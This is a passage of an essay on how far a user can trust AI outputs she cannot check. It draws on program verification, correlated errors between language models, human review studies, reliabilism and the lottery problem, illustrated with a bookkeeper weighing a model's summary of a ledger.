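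James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can only be about abstract objects. A running program is a physical process, and whether the machine behaves as the mathematics assumes is an empirical question that deduction can't settle. Ten computer scientists wrote an angry reply, complaining that he had attacked a caricature of their field. Both sides had a point. Claude's no-crash proofs are about a mathematical model of a processor and of the Linux operating system, and the guarantee lapses if a real chip departs from the model. But every program relies on the assumption that chips behave as their manuals specify, and users test it billions of times a second. Proving a program correct therefore leaves much less to worry about, even if what is left is empirical.

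John Symons and Jack Horner argued in *Software Intensive Science* (2014) that branching makes software errors uniquely hard to characterise. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no branches has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths. Testing them all at a billion paths a second would take about 40 trillion years. In a later paper, they argued that no general method of verifying software can exist.

Testers can reply that they don't need to try every path to estimate an error rate. Three thousand error-free trials drawn at random from the operational profile support a rate below 1 in 1,000, however many paths the program has. They do need to know the profile, though, and Symons and Horner could fairly question whether they do. The lack of a general method also doesn't rule out a proof for a particular program. People can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without trying every pair.

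### Tests and sources

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a customer pays $4,310.27 in one transfer without saying which of 30 open invoices it covers. A bookkeeper could spend all day searching for invoices that add up to that amount, but if a language model proposes a set, she can add it up in a minute. This check never accepts a set with the wrong sum, but it can accept a set the customer didn't mean, because the specification requires only that the sum match. Thirty invoices can form about a billion different sets, so hundreds of them might well add up to $4,310.27.

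A *test suite* is a fixed collection of inputs with known right answers, which a programmer runs after every change. It can be excellent for code that a model has written, but it checks only the inputs someone thought of. If the bookkeeper tries her formula on months with 12, 25 and 39 entries, it passes every time. If the same model writes both the formula and the tests on the assumption that no month has more than 39 entries, the tests may never include a month with 42. Even massive automated testing leaves gaps. Claude found hundreds of errors in libraries that had been thoroughly fuzz-tested.

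The natural way to check a statement of fact is to look it up. The bookkeeper can compare each figure in the summary with the ledger and will notice an invented customer, but she has to read the whole ledger to find a customer the summary left out. The ledger can also be wrong. In March someone posted a refund twice, and a summary that repeats the mistake will still match the ledger.

A second language model can look things up for her, or work out the answer separately and compare. It is practical to check every output this way, but the main worry is the 60% miss rate in the opening calculation.

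### Human review

Human reviewers, often treated as the final safeguard, miss many errors. In 1999 the spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko asked students to inspect a spreadsheet he had planted errors in. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. If 5% of outputs were wrong and reviewers rejected 2% of good ones, those detection rates would leave 1.9% of accepted outputs wrong after individual review and 0.9% after group review. The students knew the spreadsheet was suspect and were looking for ordinary human mistakes, which is probably easier than noticing a mistake in a fluent summary.

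In a 2023 experiment closer to the bookkeeper's situation, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem that the researchers expected GPT-4 to get wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got the right answer, against 60% to 70% of those who could use GPT-4. Although GPT-4 is long out of date, the finding about people is still relevant, because many of the consultants accepted a plausible wrong answer to a problem that most of their colleagues could solve unaided.

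Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as models make fewer of them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reading summaries is similar, reviewers will miss a larger share of a more accurate model's errors. The total number of missed errors would still fall, but proportionally less than the number of errors the model makes.

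Reviewers are also in short supply. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that an Anthropic model produced 23,019 candidate security bugs in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and found that 1,726 (90.8%) were real. If the other 21,119 were real at the same rate, about 1,900 of them would be false alarms, and nobody outside Anthropic would know which. This estimate is rough because the firms may not have chosen their 1,900 at random. The figures also do not measure how often reviewers overlook a model's mistake, since nobody had an independent list of the false reports.

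### Why second opinions fail together

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, both will miss the same error 1% of the time only if their misses are independent. Engineers once hoped to build very dependable systems on that assumption, by having several teams write the same program separately and using the output that most versions agreed on.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. The versions were good, with an average error rate of 0.0007 per input, according to Butler and Finelli. If they had erred independently, two or more would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs.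 Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Voting still helped. One can calculate from their counts that at least two versions in a random trio would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version, a nineteenfold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the trio's figure would have been 1.5 in a million, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 25.

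Testing may not expose the mistake of assuming that versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with two of them failing together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

The students had worked separately, so why did their programs fail together? Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Let h(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version errs on input x. On any one input, two separately written versions err independently, so both err with probability h(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

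chance that both err = average of h(x)² = (average of h)² + variance of h

Independence would give only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all programmers get each hard input wrong, and nobody gets the rest wrong. Each version then has an average error rate of 0.5%. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25%, which is a hundred times as often. This gap equals the variance in difficulty across inputs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller pointed out in 1989 that teams using different methods might find different inputs hard. The gap then equals the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which could be small or even negative. That is a good reason to choose a checker that works differently from the producer, and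 it is why Lean's developers wanted two compilers.

Language models learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, published in June 2025, found that on one set of questions, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The correlation was stronger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A more accurate checker may therefore share more of the producer's remaining mistakes.

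*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. When models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were independent and each right only 80% of the time, their majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't help a user who can't tell which model is right.

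These figures show how a miss rate of 60% could arise. Suppose a second model answers each question itself and flags any disagreement. It misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. If it errs on 5% of questions, independently of the first model, and picks the same wrong option 87% of the time when both err, it misses about 4% of the first model's errors. But the first model errs mostly on hard questions. If the second model also fails on 70% of the questions the first got wrong, it misses 0.7 × 0.87, or 61%, of the errors.

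Errors in forecasts overlap too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three older models, including GPT-4o, on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. For k forecasters with equally large errors and correlation ρ between each pair, averaging the forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

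ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging the forecasts of three models with a correlation of 0.77 would reduce the variance by only 15%. The reduction would be 53% for three people with a correlation of 0.2, and 67% for three independent forecasters.

The figure of 0.77 somewhat overstates how much the models share mistakes, because some of the shared error is luck. If a fair coin lands heads, two forecasters who both gave it a 50% chance have identical "errors", though neither made a mistake. The same is true of people, so the effect should not bias the comparison with them. However, the human range comes from other research, which may have used questions that depended less on luck.

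A second model from a different developer is worth using and is probably a better checker than the same model run again, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Measuring its miss rate requires errors that the first model actually made. Planting artificial errors, as Panko did, is easier, but the second model may catch those readily and still miss the mistakes it would have made itself.

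### Outputs with no cheap checker

The bookkeeper's summary consists mostly of figures, and she can check some of them. If one of twenty figures is wrong and she looks up five at random, she has a 25% chance of catching it. A program could check all twenty. Neither check would show whether the summary left out something the owner needed to know, or described a seasonal rise in fuel costs as a trend. To find those errors, someone has to read the ledger and decide for themselves what matters, which takes about as much work as writing the summary.

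A forecast can eventually be checked against what happens, but usually too late for the person who needed it. If the model gives a 30% chance that the firm runs out of cash by June, the bookkeeper has to decide in March whether to arrange a loan. By June she knows what happened, but one outcome is little evidence of whether 30% was a good estimate. She would need dozens of similar forecasts to find out whether the model is calibrated, and a small firm doesn't face that many cash crises.

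Advice is even harder to check. Suppose the model recommends offering the slowest-paying customer a discount for settling now, she follows the advice, and the customer pays within a week. The customer may have been about to pay anyway, in which case the firm didn't need to give the discount. She can't observe what would have happened without it, so even afterwards she can't tell whether the advice was right. She can check the figures it relies on and ask a colleague, but the colleague may be persuaded by the same plausible reasoning. Beyond that, she has to work the problem out herself or rely on the model's record on questions whose answers could be checked.

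## The case that reliability justifies belief

When the bookkeeper can't check a piece of advice, she can ask how often the model is right about things people can check. Some philosophers think a belief is justified when the way someone formed it usually leads to the truth. If they are right, a good record could justify her in believing outputs that nobody has checked.

The view that reliability justifies belief is called *process reliabilism*. Alvin Goldman gave the standard statement of it in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), where he calls a process reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Good eyesight, clear memory and sound reasoning give people justified beliefs, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation don't. Goldman's explanation is that the latter processes often lead to error.

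The believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable. A child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing it's there without any theory of eyesight. The bookkeeper can be justified in believing that a customer has moved, although she has forgotten who told her. Philosophers call this view *externalist* because what justifies a belief can lie outside the believer's awareness. *Internalists* think the believer needs reasons she could give if someone asked.

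Goldman requires reasoning only to be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that it usually gives true conclusions from true premises. He adds the condition because good reasoning from false premises often leads to a false conclusion. The premises must be justified separately. A spreadsheet's addition function is conditionally reliable. Even if it never adds wrongly, its total can be wrong because an entry is wrong. If each of 42 entries has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 96%.

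Goldman also saw that people can misuse a reliable process by ignoring what they already know. If the bookkeeper remembers that someone posted the March refund twice, the model's good record doesn't justify her in accepting its figure for refunds. But Goldman didn't think people must always gather new evidence before trusting a reliable process, so on his view the bookkeeper can believe the rest of the summary without rereading the ledger.

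### Nobody can follow every step

A person could instead believe a computed result only after following the steps that produced it. Paul Humphreys argued in a 2009 paper on computer simulations that people can't do this. He called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if at that time she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. A processor can carry out a billion operations in a second, and a person following one operation per second without a break would need about 32 years to get through them.

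Conventional software is opaque in this sense too. The bookkeeper can read her formula, but not the operations the machine uses to carry it out. If opacity alone ruled out justified belief, hardly anyone would be justified in believing a spreadsheet total. Durán distinguishes this difficulty of surveying a complex method from a second problem, that nobody may be able to tell which parts of a system mattered for a particular output. An expert could trace the bookkeeper's wrong total to the range of rows in her formula, but nobody could yet do the same for a language model that named the wrong late-paying customer.

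Human judgment is also partly opaque. Koskinen requires that someone be able to explain, on request, the criteria behind a scientific classification. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that trust in AI-based science doesn't need full transparency, and that Koskinen overlooks how similar human and AI opacity are. An experienced bookkeeper, for instance, may sense that an invoice is forged before she can say why, and the reasons she gives later may not be the ones that made her suspicious. Her colleagues can reasonably believe her if she is usually right. They can also question her and hold her responsible for mistakes, but this makes her judgment about the invoice more likely to be true only if it makes her more careful.

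### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Nico Formanek introduced computational reliabilism in 2018 by applying Goldman's view to computer simulations. The theory ties justified belief in an output to the reliability of the algorithm, but they also wanted people to have reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that this makes the theory partly internalist. Suppose the bookkeeper's model errs on one summary in 1,000 but nobody has measured this. On Goldman's view, her beliefs may already be justified even if she can't tell. Durán and Formanek would want her, or someone, to have evidence that the model is reliable first.

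Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning and sorted the evidence into three types of *reliability indicator*:

- *Technical performance.* Developers can compare a program's forecast of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of it. Past failures count too. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses after inadequate software testing. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent safety mechanism to stop a software failure from hurting someone.
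- *Scientific practice.* A program deserves more belief if it uses concepts and theories that researchers have good reason to accept. BenevolentAI's software suggested an arthritis drug, baricitinib, for COVID-19, using a network of known links between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán imagines a version that suggested the same drug from patterns in data alone, and thinks nobody would be justified in believing it before clinical trials.
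- *Social assessment.* Other researchers debate and test the results. Favalli and colleagues warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against viruses. The team that had proposed the drug accepted limits on its use, and later laboratory tests supported the proposal.

Durán also discusses a program that predicted patients' risk from pneumonia. It rated people with asthma as low risk, which was statistically accurate because hospitals gave them more care. A doctor who took the rating to mean that they needed less care would have been badly wrong. The bookkeeper could make the same mistake with a customer who pays on time because she always telephones him. If she stops calling because a model predicts that he will pay on time, he may pay late.

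### The face classifier

Durán's main example of accuracy without justification is a 2016 program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained to label people "criminal" or "non-criminal" from their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people with convictions or people the police were looking for.

The program scored 0.954, which Durán reads as about 95% of photos labelled correctly, but strictly the score measures how well the program distinguishes the two groups, not its accuracy. When Wu and Zhang retrained the program on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that it hadn't simply memorised the photos.

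Durán argues that this program's output does not justify believing that someone is a criminal, however accurate the program is. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the program has no connection to any accepted theory of crime. Ptolemy's model of the heavens was also accurate in predicting the positions of planets, but it misdescribed how they move. Durán adds that developers can produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings.

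A reliabilist could reject the program on its error rate alone, because criminals made up a much larger share of the study's photos than of a normal population. Suppose it labels 95% of criminals and 95% of non-criminals correctly. In the study, about 93% of the people it called criminal would have been criminals. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them with convictions, it would correctly flag 95 people and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of its "criminal" labels would be right.

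So the example allows two readings of the indicators. They might only be evidence about the error rate in use, so someone who already knew that rate could ignore them. Or they might be a separate requirement, so that even a program that hardly ever erred in use wouldn't justify belief without them. Durán seems to intend the second reading, since he calls good technical performance necessary but not sufficient. But the more the justification depends on this separate requirement, the less it depends on reliability. The first reading fits Goldman's view better, and even on that reading, justification requires much more than an accuracy figure from one set of test data.

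### Can a good record replace an explanation?

In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or responsibility. They present computational reliabilism as an account of the reliance. Baron makes a similar division when he argues that trust in AI needs no explanation.

Baron accepts that some kinds of trust require an explanation. Someone who trusts a neighbour to look after her cat may expect the neighbour to feel obliged to do it, and that expectation is reasonable only if she has some understanding of the neighbour's motives. But Baron thinks it is a mistake to trust current AI systems in this way, because they have no goodwill or moral commitments. The kinds of trust that suit AI are weaker. A user may stop questioning a system, or give it authority to make certain decisions, much as a client gives a lawyer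 power of attorney. Baron argues that a good record can support both without an explanation.

Fan's reply, *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*, rejects this because the systems are opaque. Robertson, who sides with Baron, reads him as claiming that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have "a sound inductive basis", meaning past results that are a good guide to future ones.

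Cases in which past results were a poor guide give Fan's conclusion some support. Nothing in the earlier runs of the program with the 16-bit run counter suggested that it would fail, but anyone who understood the counter could have predicted the failure. Baron's alien recipe device might likewise have a fixed stock of good recipes that will run out next week.

A defender of Baron can answer that explanations are useful in such cases only because they help people predict errors, and that other evidence can sometimes do this as well. Explanations also fail, as when the Ariane engineers understood the conversion in their software but were wrong about the values it would receive. In the ABC interview, Baron accepts that an explanation makes a system easier to rely on but denies that it is strictly necessary. That seems right, although it is harder for users to show that a system's record still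 applies when they have no explanation of how it works.

He also argues, less convincingly, that people can stop questioning a system for practical reasons, because constant doubt would get in the way of using it. The bookkeeper has such a reason when she is busy at the end of every month, but it doesn't make the summary any more likely to be right.

People may also need explanations for reasons other than deciding what to believe. Baron's example is someone who receives a large debt notice from the government and can't challenge it if officials say only that AI worked it out. The government owes that person an explanation, even if the figure is probably correct. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, also defends asking for more than accuracy.

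### Which cases count

Reliabilists have to say which process they are measuring, and over what range of inputs. This is known as the *generality problem*, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman made it a central objection to reliabilism in 1998. Suppose the March summary says that fuel costs rose most, and the bookkeeper believes it. The table gives invented error rates for several accurate descriptions of what she did:

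| What she did | Share of such beliefs that are false |
|---|---|
| Believed a chatbot | 10% |
| Believed this model about a small firm's accounts | 0.1% |
| Believed this model about a month with a refund posted twice | 30% |
| Believed this sentence about this ledger, from a deterministic model | 0% or 100% |

Her one belief looks justified on some descriptions of how she formed it and unjustified on others. The broadest description groups her with people asking about football and medicine. The narrowest makes every true belief justified and every false one unjustified, so nobody could make a reasonable mistake or be right by luck.

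In 2004 James Beebe proposed a statistical rule for choosing which kind of process to measure. The rule starts with a general kind and keeps dividing it until no further detail would change the error rate. For Excel's day-of-the-week function, this gives two groups, the answers for dates before March 1900, which are always wrong, and the answers for later dates, which are always right. A user who had never heard of the fault would then be justified in believing an answer exactly when it was correct. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson showed in 2013 that, in general, Beebe's rule either gives no definite answer or makes reliability the same as truth.

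Stefan Buijsman addresses the problem for AI in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (2024). Many AI systems are reliable on a limited range of inputs but not on all possible inputs, and he argues that describing the process more finely doesn't solve this. He proposes counting only cases that resemble the actual one, both in the content of the belief and in the input. For the bookkeeper, these would be claims about rising costs, drawn from ledgers like hers. The model's errors about football and its success at translating poetry would no longer count.

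This restriction is sensible, but someone still has to decide which ledgers are like hers. A bookkeeper may see two ledgers as alike when they differ in one refund that the model handles badly, or as very different when the model handles both well. Testers can look for the differences that affect the model's accuracy, but they can't identify them by inspecting the model.

Magnus gives an example of how hard it can be to judge the range from outside. People often test a source on subjects they know and, if it does well, believe it on related subjects they don't know. This is reasonable with an ordinary source, because it would be a coincidence if its knowledge ended exactly where theirs did.

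Magnus asked ChatGPT about the argument from inductive risk, a well-known idea in the philosophy of science about the consequences of accepting a false hypothesis. The answers could be quite good. He then asked about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a related label that appears in only a handful of papers, and often got terrible answers. One answer listed Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis in place of Rudner and Douglas. When he asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, the chatbot replied that it had no information.

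The model was from 2023, but there is reason to expect something similar from later ones. Models make more errors on obscure facts, and readers also tend to know little about obscure subjects, so a model's knowledge may end near the point where the reader's does. The example also shows that the input includes earlier parts of the conversation, so testing each question separately may measure reliability over the wrong range of inputs.

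The generality problem therefore supports Magnus's objection to a single error rate for chatbots, but narrower rates can still be meaningful. For example, "This version errs on one summary in 1,000 for firms of this size and kind" is a sound claim, though it is harder to establish than "this chatbot is 95% accurate".

### Does conventional software have the same problem?

The same choice arises for the Excel function. It covers almost three million dates, from 1900 to the end of 9999, and gives the wrong day for 59 of them. Its error rate is about 0.002% over the whole calendar, 5% for the historian's letters and 100% for January and February 1900. Reliabilism alone doesn't determine which of these rates should be used to judge whether the historian is justified in believing a particular answer.

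With conventional software, people can often settle which inputs count as similar. Nobody disputes that a letter from 1902 falls on the safe side of Excel's date error. Even before anyone has found a fault, programmers can use the code to judge similarity. If a function treats every positive whole number below 32,767 in the same way, they have a reason to count those numbers as similar. Another program may have a special rule for one number within that range, but programmers can look for that rule.

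Code doesn't always lead people to the right range, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed. With machine learning, the range can be less obvious and depend on local practice. Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as only locally reliable. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to what local doctors considered best. (Disagreeing with local doctors isn't always an error, so these comparisons measure fit with local practice as well as accuracy.)

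Conventional software and language models therefore face the same philosophical problem, but a defensible range is usually easier to find for conventional software. The bookkeeper, for example, can herself specify her formula's range as months with at most 39 entries.

### The user, the stakes and the certifier

Schmidt and Blatt argue that even a reliable program doesn't produce beliefs by itself. A person sees the output and interprets it, so the process that needs to be reliable includes that person. They discuss a rescue robot from the German research project KIARA that helps emergency services explore places that may be radioactive. When its screen shows "door, 100%", a new user may be certain a door is there, while someone who knows the system will be more cautious.

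The robot also draws a radiation map, but it detects radiation only from solid objects. A police officer who knows this won't conclude from a blank map that a contaminated laboratory is safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 readings are misleading. An untrained officer who believes them all has false beliefs 5% of the time. A trained officer who disregards 40 of the misleading readings and 19 of the good ones is left with 10 false beliefs out of 941, or about 1%. The robot is identical in both cases, so a developer who reports only the robot's error rate leaves out part of the process. Schmidt and Blatt note that Durán now accepts that the process is wider than the algorithm, though they say he hasn't worked out the consequences.

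They also object that computational reliabilism doesn't specify how reliable a process must be. They think the required reliability depends on what is at stake, an idea called *pragmatic encroachment*. The standard example is a man who drives past his bank on a Friday, sees a long queue, and decides to deposit a cheque on Saturday because he remembers the bank is open then. If a late deposit would cost him a small fine, most people would say he knows the bank will be open. If a late deposit would be disastrous, many would say he doesn't know and ought to check, although his evidence is the same.

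Other philosophers say that stakes affect only what it is sensible to do. On their view, the man's belief is equally justified in both cases, but he should act on it without checking only when little depends on it. The bookkeeper can mostly ignore this dispute because she is deciding whether to use the summary unchecked, and both sides would tell her to be more careful if the owner is about to take out a loan based on it.

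Most users can't assess a system's reliability themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. A certifier would examine how the system performs and how people use it, possibly with something like a clinical trial. It would also need what they call a *construction model*, which describes the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems that developers expect and what they have done about them. This is much less than a full explanation of each output, but it is more than a record of past results, and nobody could supply it for Baron's alien device.

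Certification could also help with the choice of range, because a certifier has to write down what the certificate covers. The certificate for the bookkeeper's model might cover one version, used on ledgers in one currency by people who can recognise a duplicate entry. She would then know that it didn't apply once the firm started trading abroad or the company replaced the model.

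## Why a high chance of being right may not be enough

Suppose a certifier has confirmed that the bookkeeper's model errs on only one summary in 1,000 for firms like hers. Some philosophers would say she still can't know from this that the summary on her desk is right. Their best-known argument is based on lotteries.

Suppose someone holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't seen the result. The chance that her ticket lost is 99.9999%, yet many philosophers say she doesn't know that it lost. If she reads in a newspaper that another number won, she does know, even though newspapers misprint results perhaps more than once in a million times. Philosophers call the problem of explaining this difference the *lottery problem*.

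Pritchard asks readers who doubt the difference to imagine that someone else tears up their lottery ticket purely because of the long odds. He thinks they would be appalled and would say that this person didn't know the ticket had lost.

*What Else Justification Could Be*, by the philosopher Martin Smith, gives an example that makes it less convincing to answer that the ticket was simply worth money. Bob has one ticket in a community lottery with 100 tickets and one in a national lottery with a million. He hears on television that another number won the community lottery, but the national broadcast is delayed. Smith thinks Bob could now reasonably sell his community ticket for a cent, but not his national one.

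Suppose announcers read out a wrong number once in 1,000 draws. The chance that Bob's community ticket won is then about 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the chance that his national ticket won. If both prizes were $1 million, the community ticket would be worth about $10 and the national one $1. So expected winnings can't explain why it seems fine to part with the community ticket. Perhaps people just forget that announcers make mistakes, but the philosophers discussed below think the intuition reflects a real difference between the two tickets.

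### Safe belief

A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. Pritchard holds that knowledge requires safe belief. The bookkeeper's belief that her ticket lost is unsafe, because only a few coloured balls had to fall differently for the ticket to win, and she would still have believed that it lost. Far more would have to change for a respected newspaper to print the wrong result, because it checks lottery results carefully. On this view, safety depends on how different the world would have to be for the belief to be false, and even a small difference can be improbable.

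It is hard to say how much a possible world must differ from ours before it no longer counts as close. The philosopher Mark McEvoy points out that misprints happen, so a world with one may be quite close to ours. Physics also allows a tiny chance of almost any disaster. If every such chance counted, nobody would know anything about the future, a difficulty described in 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne maps out Williamsonian safety conditions in epistemology*. Timothy Williamson, another defender of safe belief, argues in *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio* that people often know things about the future despite a small chance of being wrong. But then something other than chance has to settle which possibilities are close. According to 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*, Williamson sometimes declines to define closeness independently of knowledge. This protects the theory from counterexamples,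 but it also means the theory can't help us find out whether the bookkeeper knows that her summary is right.

Zhao (2026) gives a different kind of counterexample in *Solving the Lottery Problem*. Jimmy buys one of 100,000 lottery tickets and, because of the odds, believes he will lose. He doesn't know that the company has run out of money and plans to name an unsold ticket as the winner. His belief could not easily be false, since the company would have to find the money, change its mind and then draw his number. Yet he seems to know no more than any other ticket holder.

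A defender of the safety requirement can say that knowledge has other requirements too, and that Jimmy's belief is safe but fails one of them. Zhao replies that Jimmy's belief has the same defect as an ordinary ticket holder's, so that defect can't be a lack of safety. This weakens the claim that ordinary ticket holders lack knowledge because their beliefs are unsafe. But knowledge could still require safety, because an ordinary ticket holder's belief might be unsafe as well as having the defect it shares with Jimmy's.

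### Errors that call for an explanation

Smith's own account begins with a computer that uses a random value to set its background colour. Of the million possible values, 999,999 make it blue and one makes it red. Smith switches it on and leaves the room. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random choice, walks in and sees a blue screen.

Smith has a 99.9999% chance of being right about the colour. Bruce's chance is probably lower, since he might be hallucinating or a coloured light might be shining on the screen. But Bruce can simply say that the background is blue, while Smith ought to say that it is very likely blue. If Bruce is wrong, something must have gone wrong with his eyes or the lighting, whereas an error by Smith needs no explanation beyond a different number having come up.

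Smith says that Bruce's evidence gives his belief *normic support*, meaning that, given the evidence, the belief would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. He thinks a belief needs such support to be justified, so on his account Bob isn't even justified in believing that his national ticket lost.

A wrong total in the bookkeeper's spreadsheet has an explanation, such as a formula that stops at row 40. A language model that picks tokens at random can err just because an unlikely token came up. At temperature zero, with repeatable arithmetic, there is no random draw, so an error must have a cause somewhere in the model's numbers. It isn't clear that this would satisfy Smith, who wants errors to come from some identifiable interference, because a model that always misreads double refunds is working as it usually does.

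Smith himself discusses an awkward result of his account. In his example, he invites fifty people to dinner and all of them accept. Each is 90% likely to come, and anyone's absence would have an explanation, such as a cold or a car accident. His evidence therefore gives normic support to the belief that any one guest will come and, by his definition, to the belief that all fifty will. The chance that all fifty come is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. Smith considers avoiding this result by requiring a minimum probability for justification, but he also explores accepting that such an improbable belief can be justified.

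Another objection comes from the law, where Smith has proposed that courts require normic support. Suppose a bus injures a pedestrian who can't remember its colour, and one company runs 90% of the buses in town. Most people think a court shouldn't hold that company liable on the percentage alone, though they would accept testimony from an eyewitness who might be wrong more than 10% of the time. Normic support explains the difference, because an eyewitness's mistake would need explaining, while the bus belonging to the smaller company wouldn't.

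In *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, Di Bello objects that Smith's requirement would exclude far more than bare percentages. In one American rape case, the only evidence identifying the defendant was a match found by searching a DNA database. The court heard that the chance of a random person matching was between 1 in 5 billion and 1 in 185 billion. A coincidental match would need no special explanation, so Smith's requirement would block the conviction. But two people could also happen to have matching fingerprints, or look so alike that an eyewitness confuses them. Di Bello argues that if DNA evidence fails the requirement, so does nearly all the evidence that courts use to identify people.

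### Believing something because it is true

Zhao prefers *explanationism*, the view that a person knows something only if its truth is a prominent part of what explains her belief. The draw explains what the newspaper printed, which explains why its reader believes her ticket lost. Someone who has only considered the odds would believe the same thing whichever ticket won. The company's secret plan plays no part in explaining Jimmy's belief either, so explanationism covers his case without requiring a measure of how close any possibility is.

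However, "prominent" is nearly as vague as "easily". Zhao imagines a father who finds that his lottery ticket lost. To spare his son Tom's feelings, the father tells him only that the odds were very long, and Tom concludes that the ticket lost. The loss is part of the reason the father said this, but Tom doesn't seem to know that the ticket lost. Zhao replies that the father's wish to protect Tom is the more prominent explanation.

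Beliefs about the future are also difficult, since tomorrow's sunrise can't cause anyone to believe in it today. Zhao answers that because the sun rises every day, people have often seen it rise, and so they believe that it rises every day. That general belief implies that it will rise tomorrow, whereas long odds against winning a lottery don't imply that any particular ticket will lose. Similarly, he argues that rubbish bags dropped down a chute normally reach the basement, so this one will too. But someone who worries that this bag might get stuck is asking whether the circumstances are normal, and the general belief about bags doesn't settle that.

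Explanationism does give the bookkeeper a reason to ask why the model wrote in its summary that rent rose most. If it wrote this because the ledger showed it, the truth helps explain her belief. If it wrote this because rent often rises most in the accounts it learned from, the sentence may be true, but its truth does little to explain her belief. She can test which happened by changing a copy of the ledger so that fuel rose most and seeing whether the summary changes too.

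These accounts differ on the Miller-Rabin test for prime numbers. A composite number has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing twenty rounds, and when one does pass, the cause is bad luck in the random draws. Under Smith's requirement, it therefore seems that we may not believe a number is prime on the grounds that it passed. Under Zhao's account we may, since a prime number passes because it is prime.

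Safe belief gives a less clear answer. A prime number could not have been composite, so any belief that it is prime is trivially safe, however someone arrived at it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* lists such necessary truths among the theory's problems. Defenders usually respond by asking whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief on a similar question. The test could have led to one if the number had been composite, since different random draws would be enough to produce a wrong answer, as with the lottery balls. A defender must then either deny that the test can give knowledge or admit that probability matters.

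### When statistics do justify belief

Silva (2023), in *Merely statistical evidence*, accepts that long odds don't justify believing that an ordinary lottery ticket lost, but argues that statistical evidence is sometimes enough. In his main example, a lottery machine scans handwritten numbers, discards the odd ones and picks a winner at random from the rest. Very rarely, it misreads an odd number as even. Someone who knows this and holds an odd number can justifiably believe that it lost, despite the small chance that it won.

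He gives a similar pair of cases about theft. A phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present. If the only evidence is that men in Jake's community steal phones ten times as often as women, we aren't justified in believing that Jake took it. We are justified if the evidence is that Jake himself has regularly stolen phones for years, even if the probability that he took this one is no higher.

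Silva explains both pairs by *goal-directed dispositions*, his term for tendencies that are part of a thing's working properly. The biased machine is meant to reject odd numbers, so an odd winner would mean that it had malfunctioned. An ordinary lottery works properly whichever ticket it picks. Jake's stealing counts as the product of a goal-directed disposition because properly functioning people act on their choices, and he tends to choose to steal. This fits Smith's account well, since malfunctions call for an explanation.

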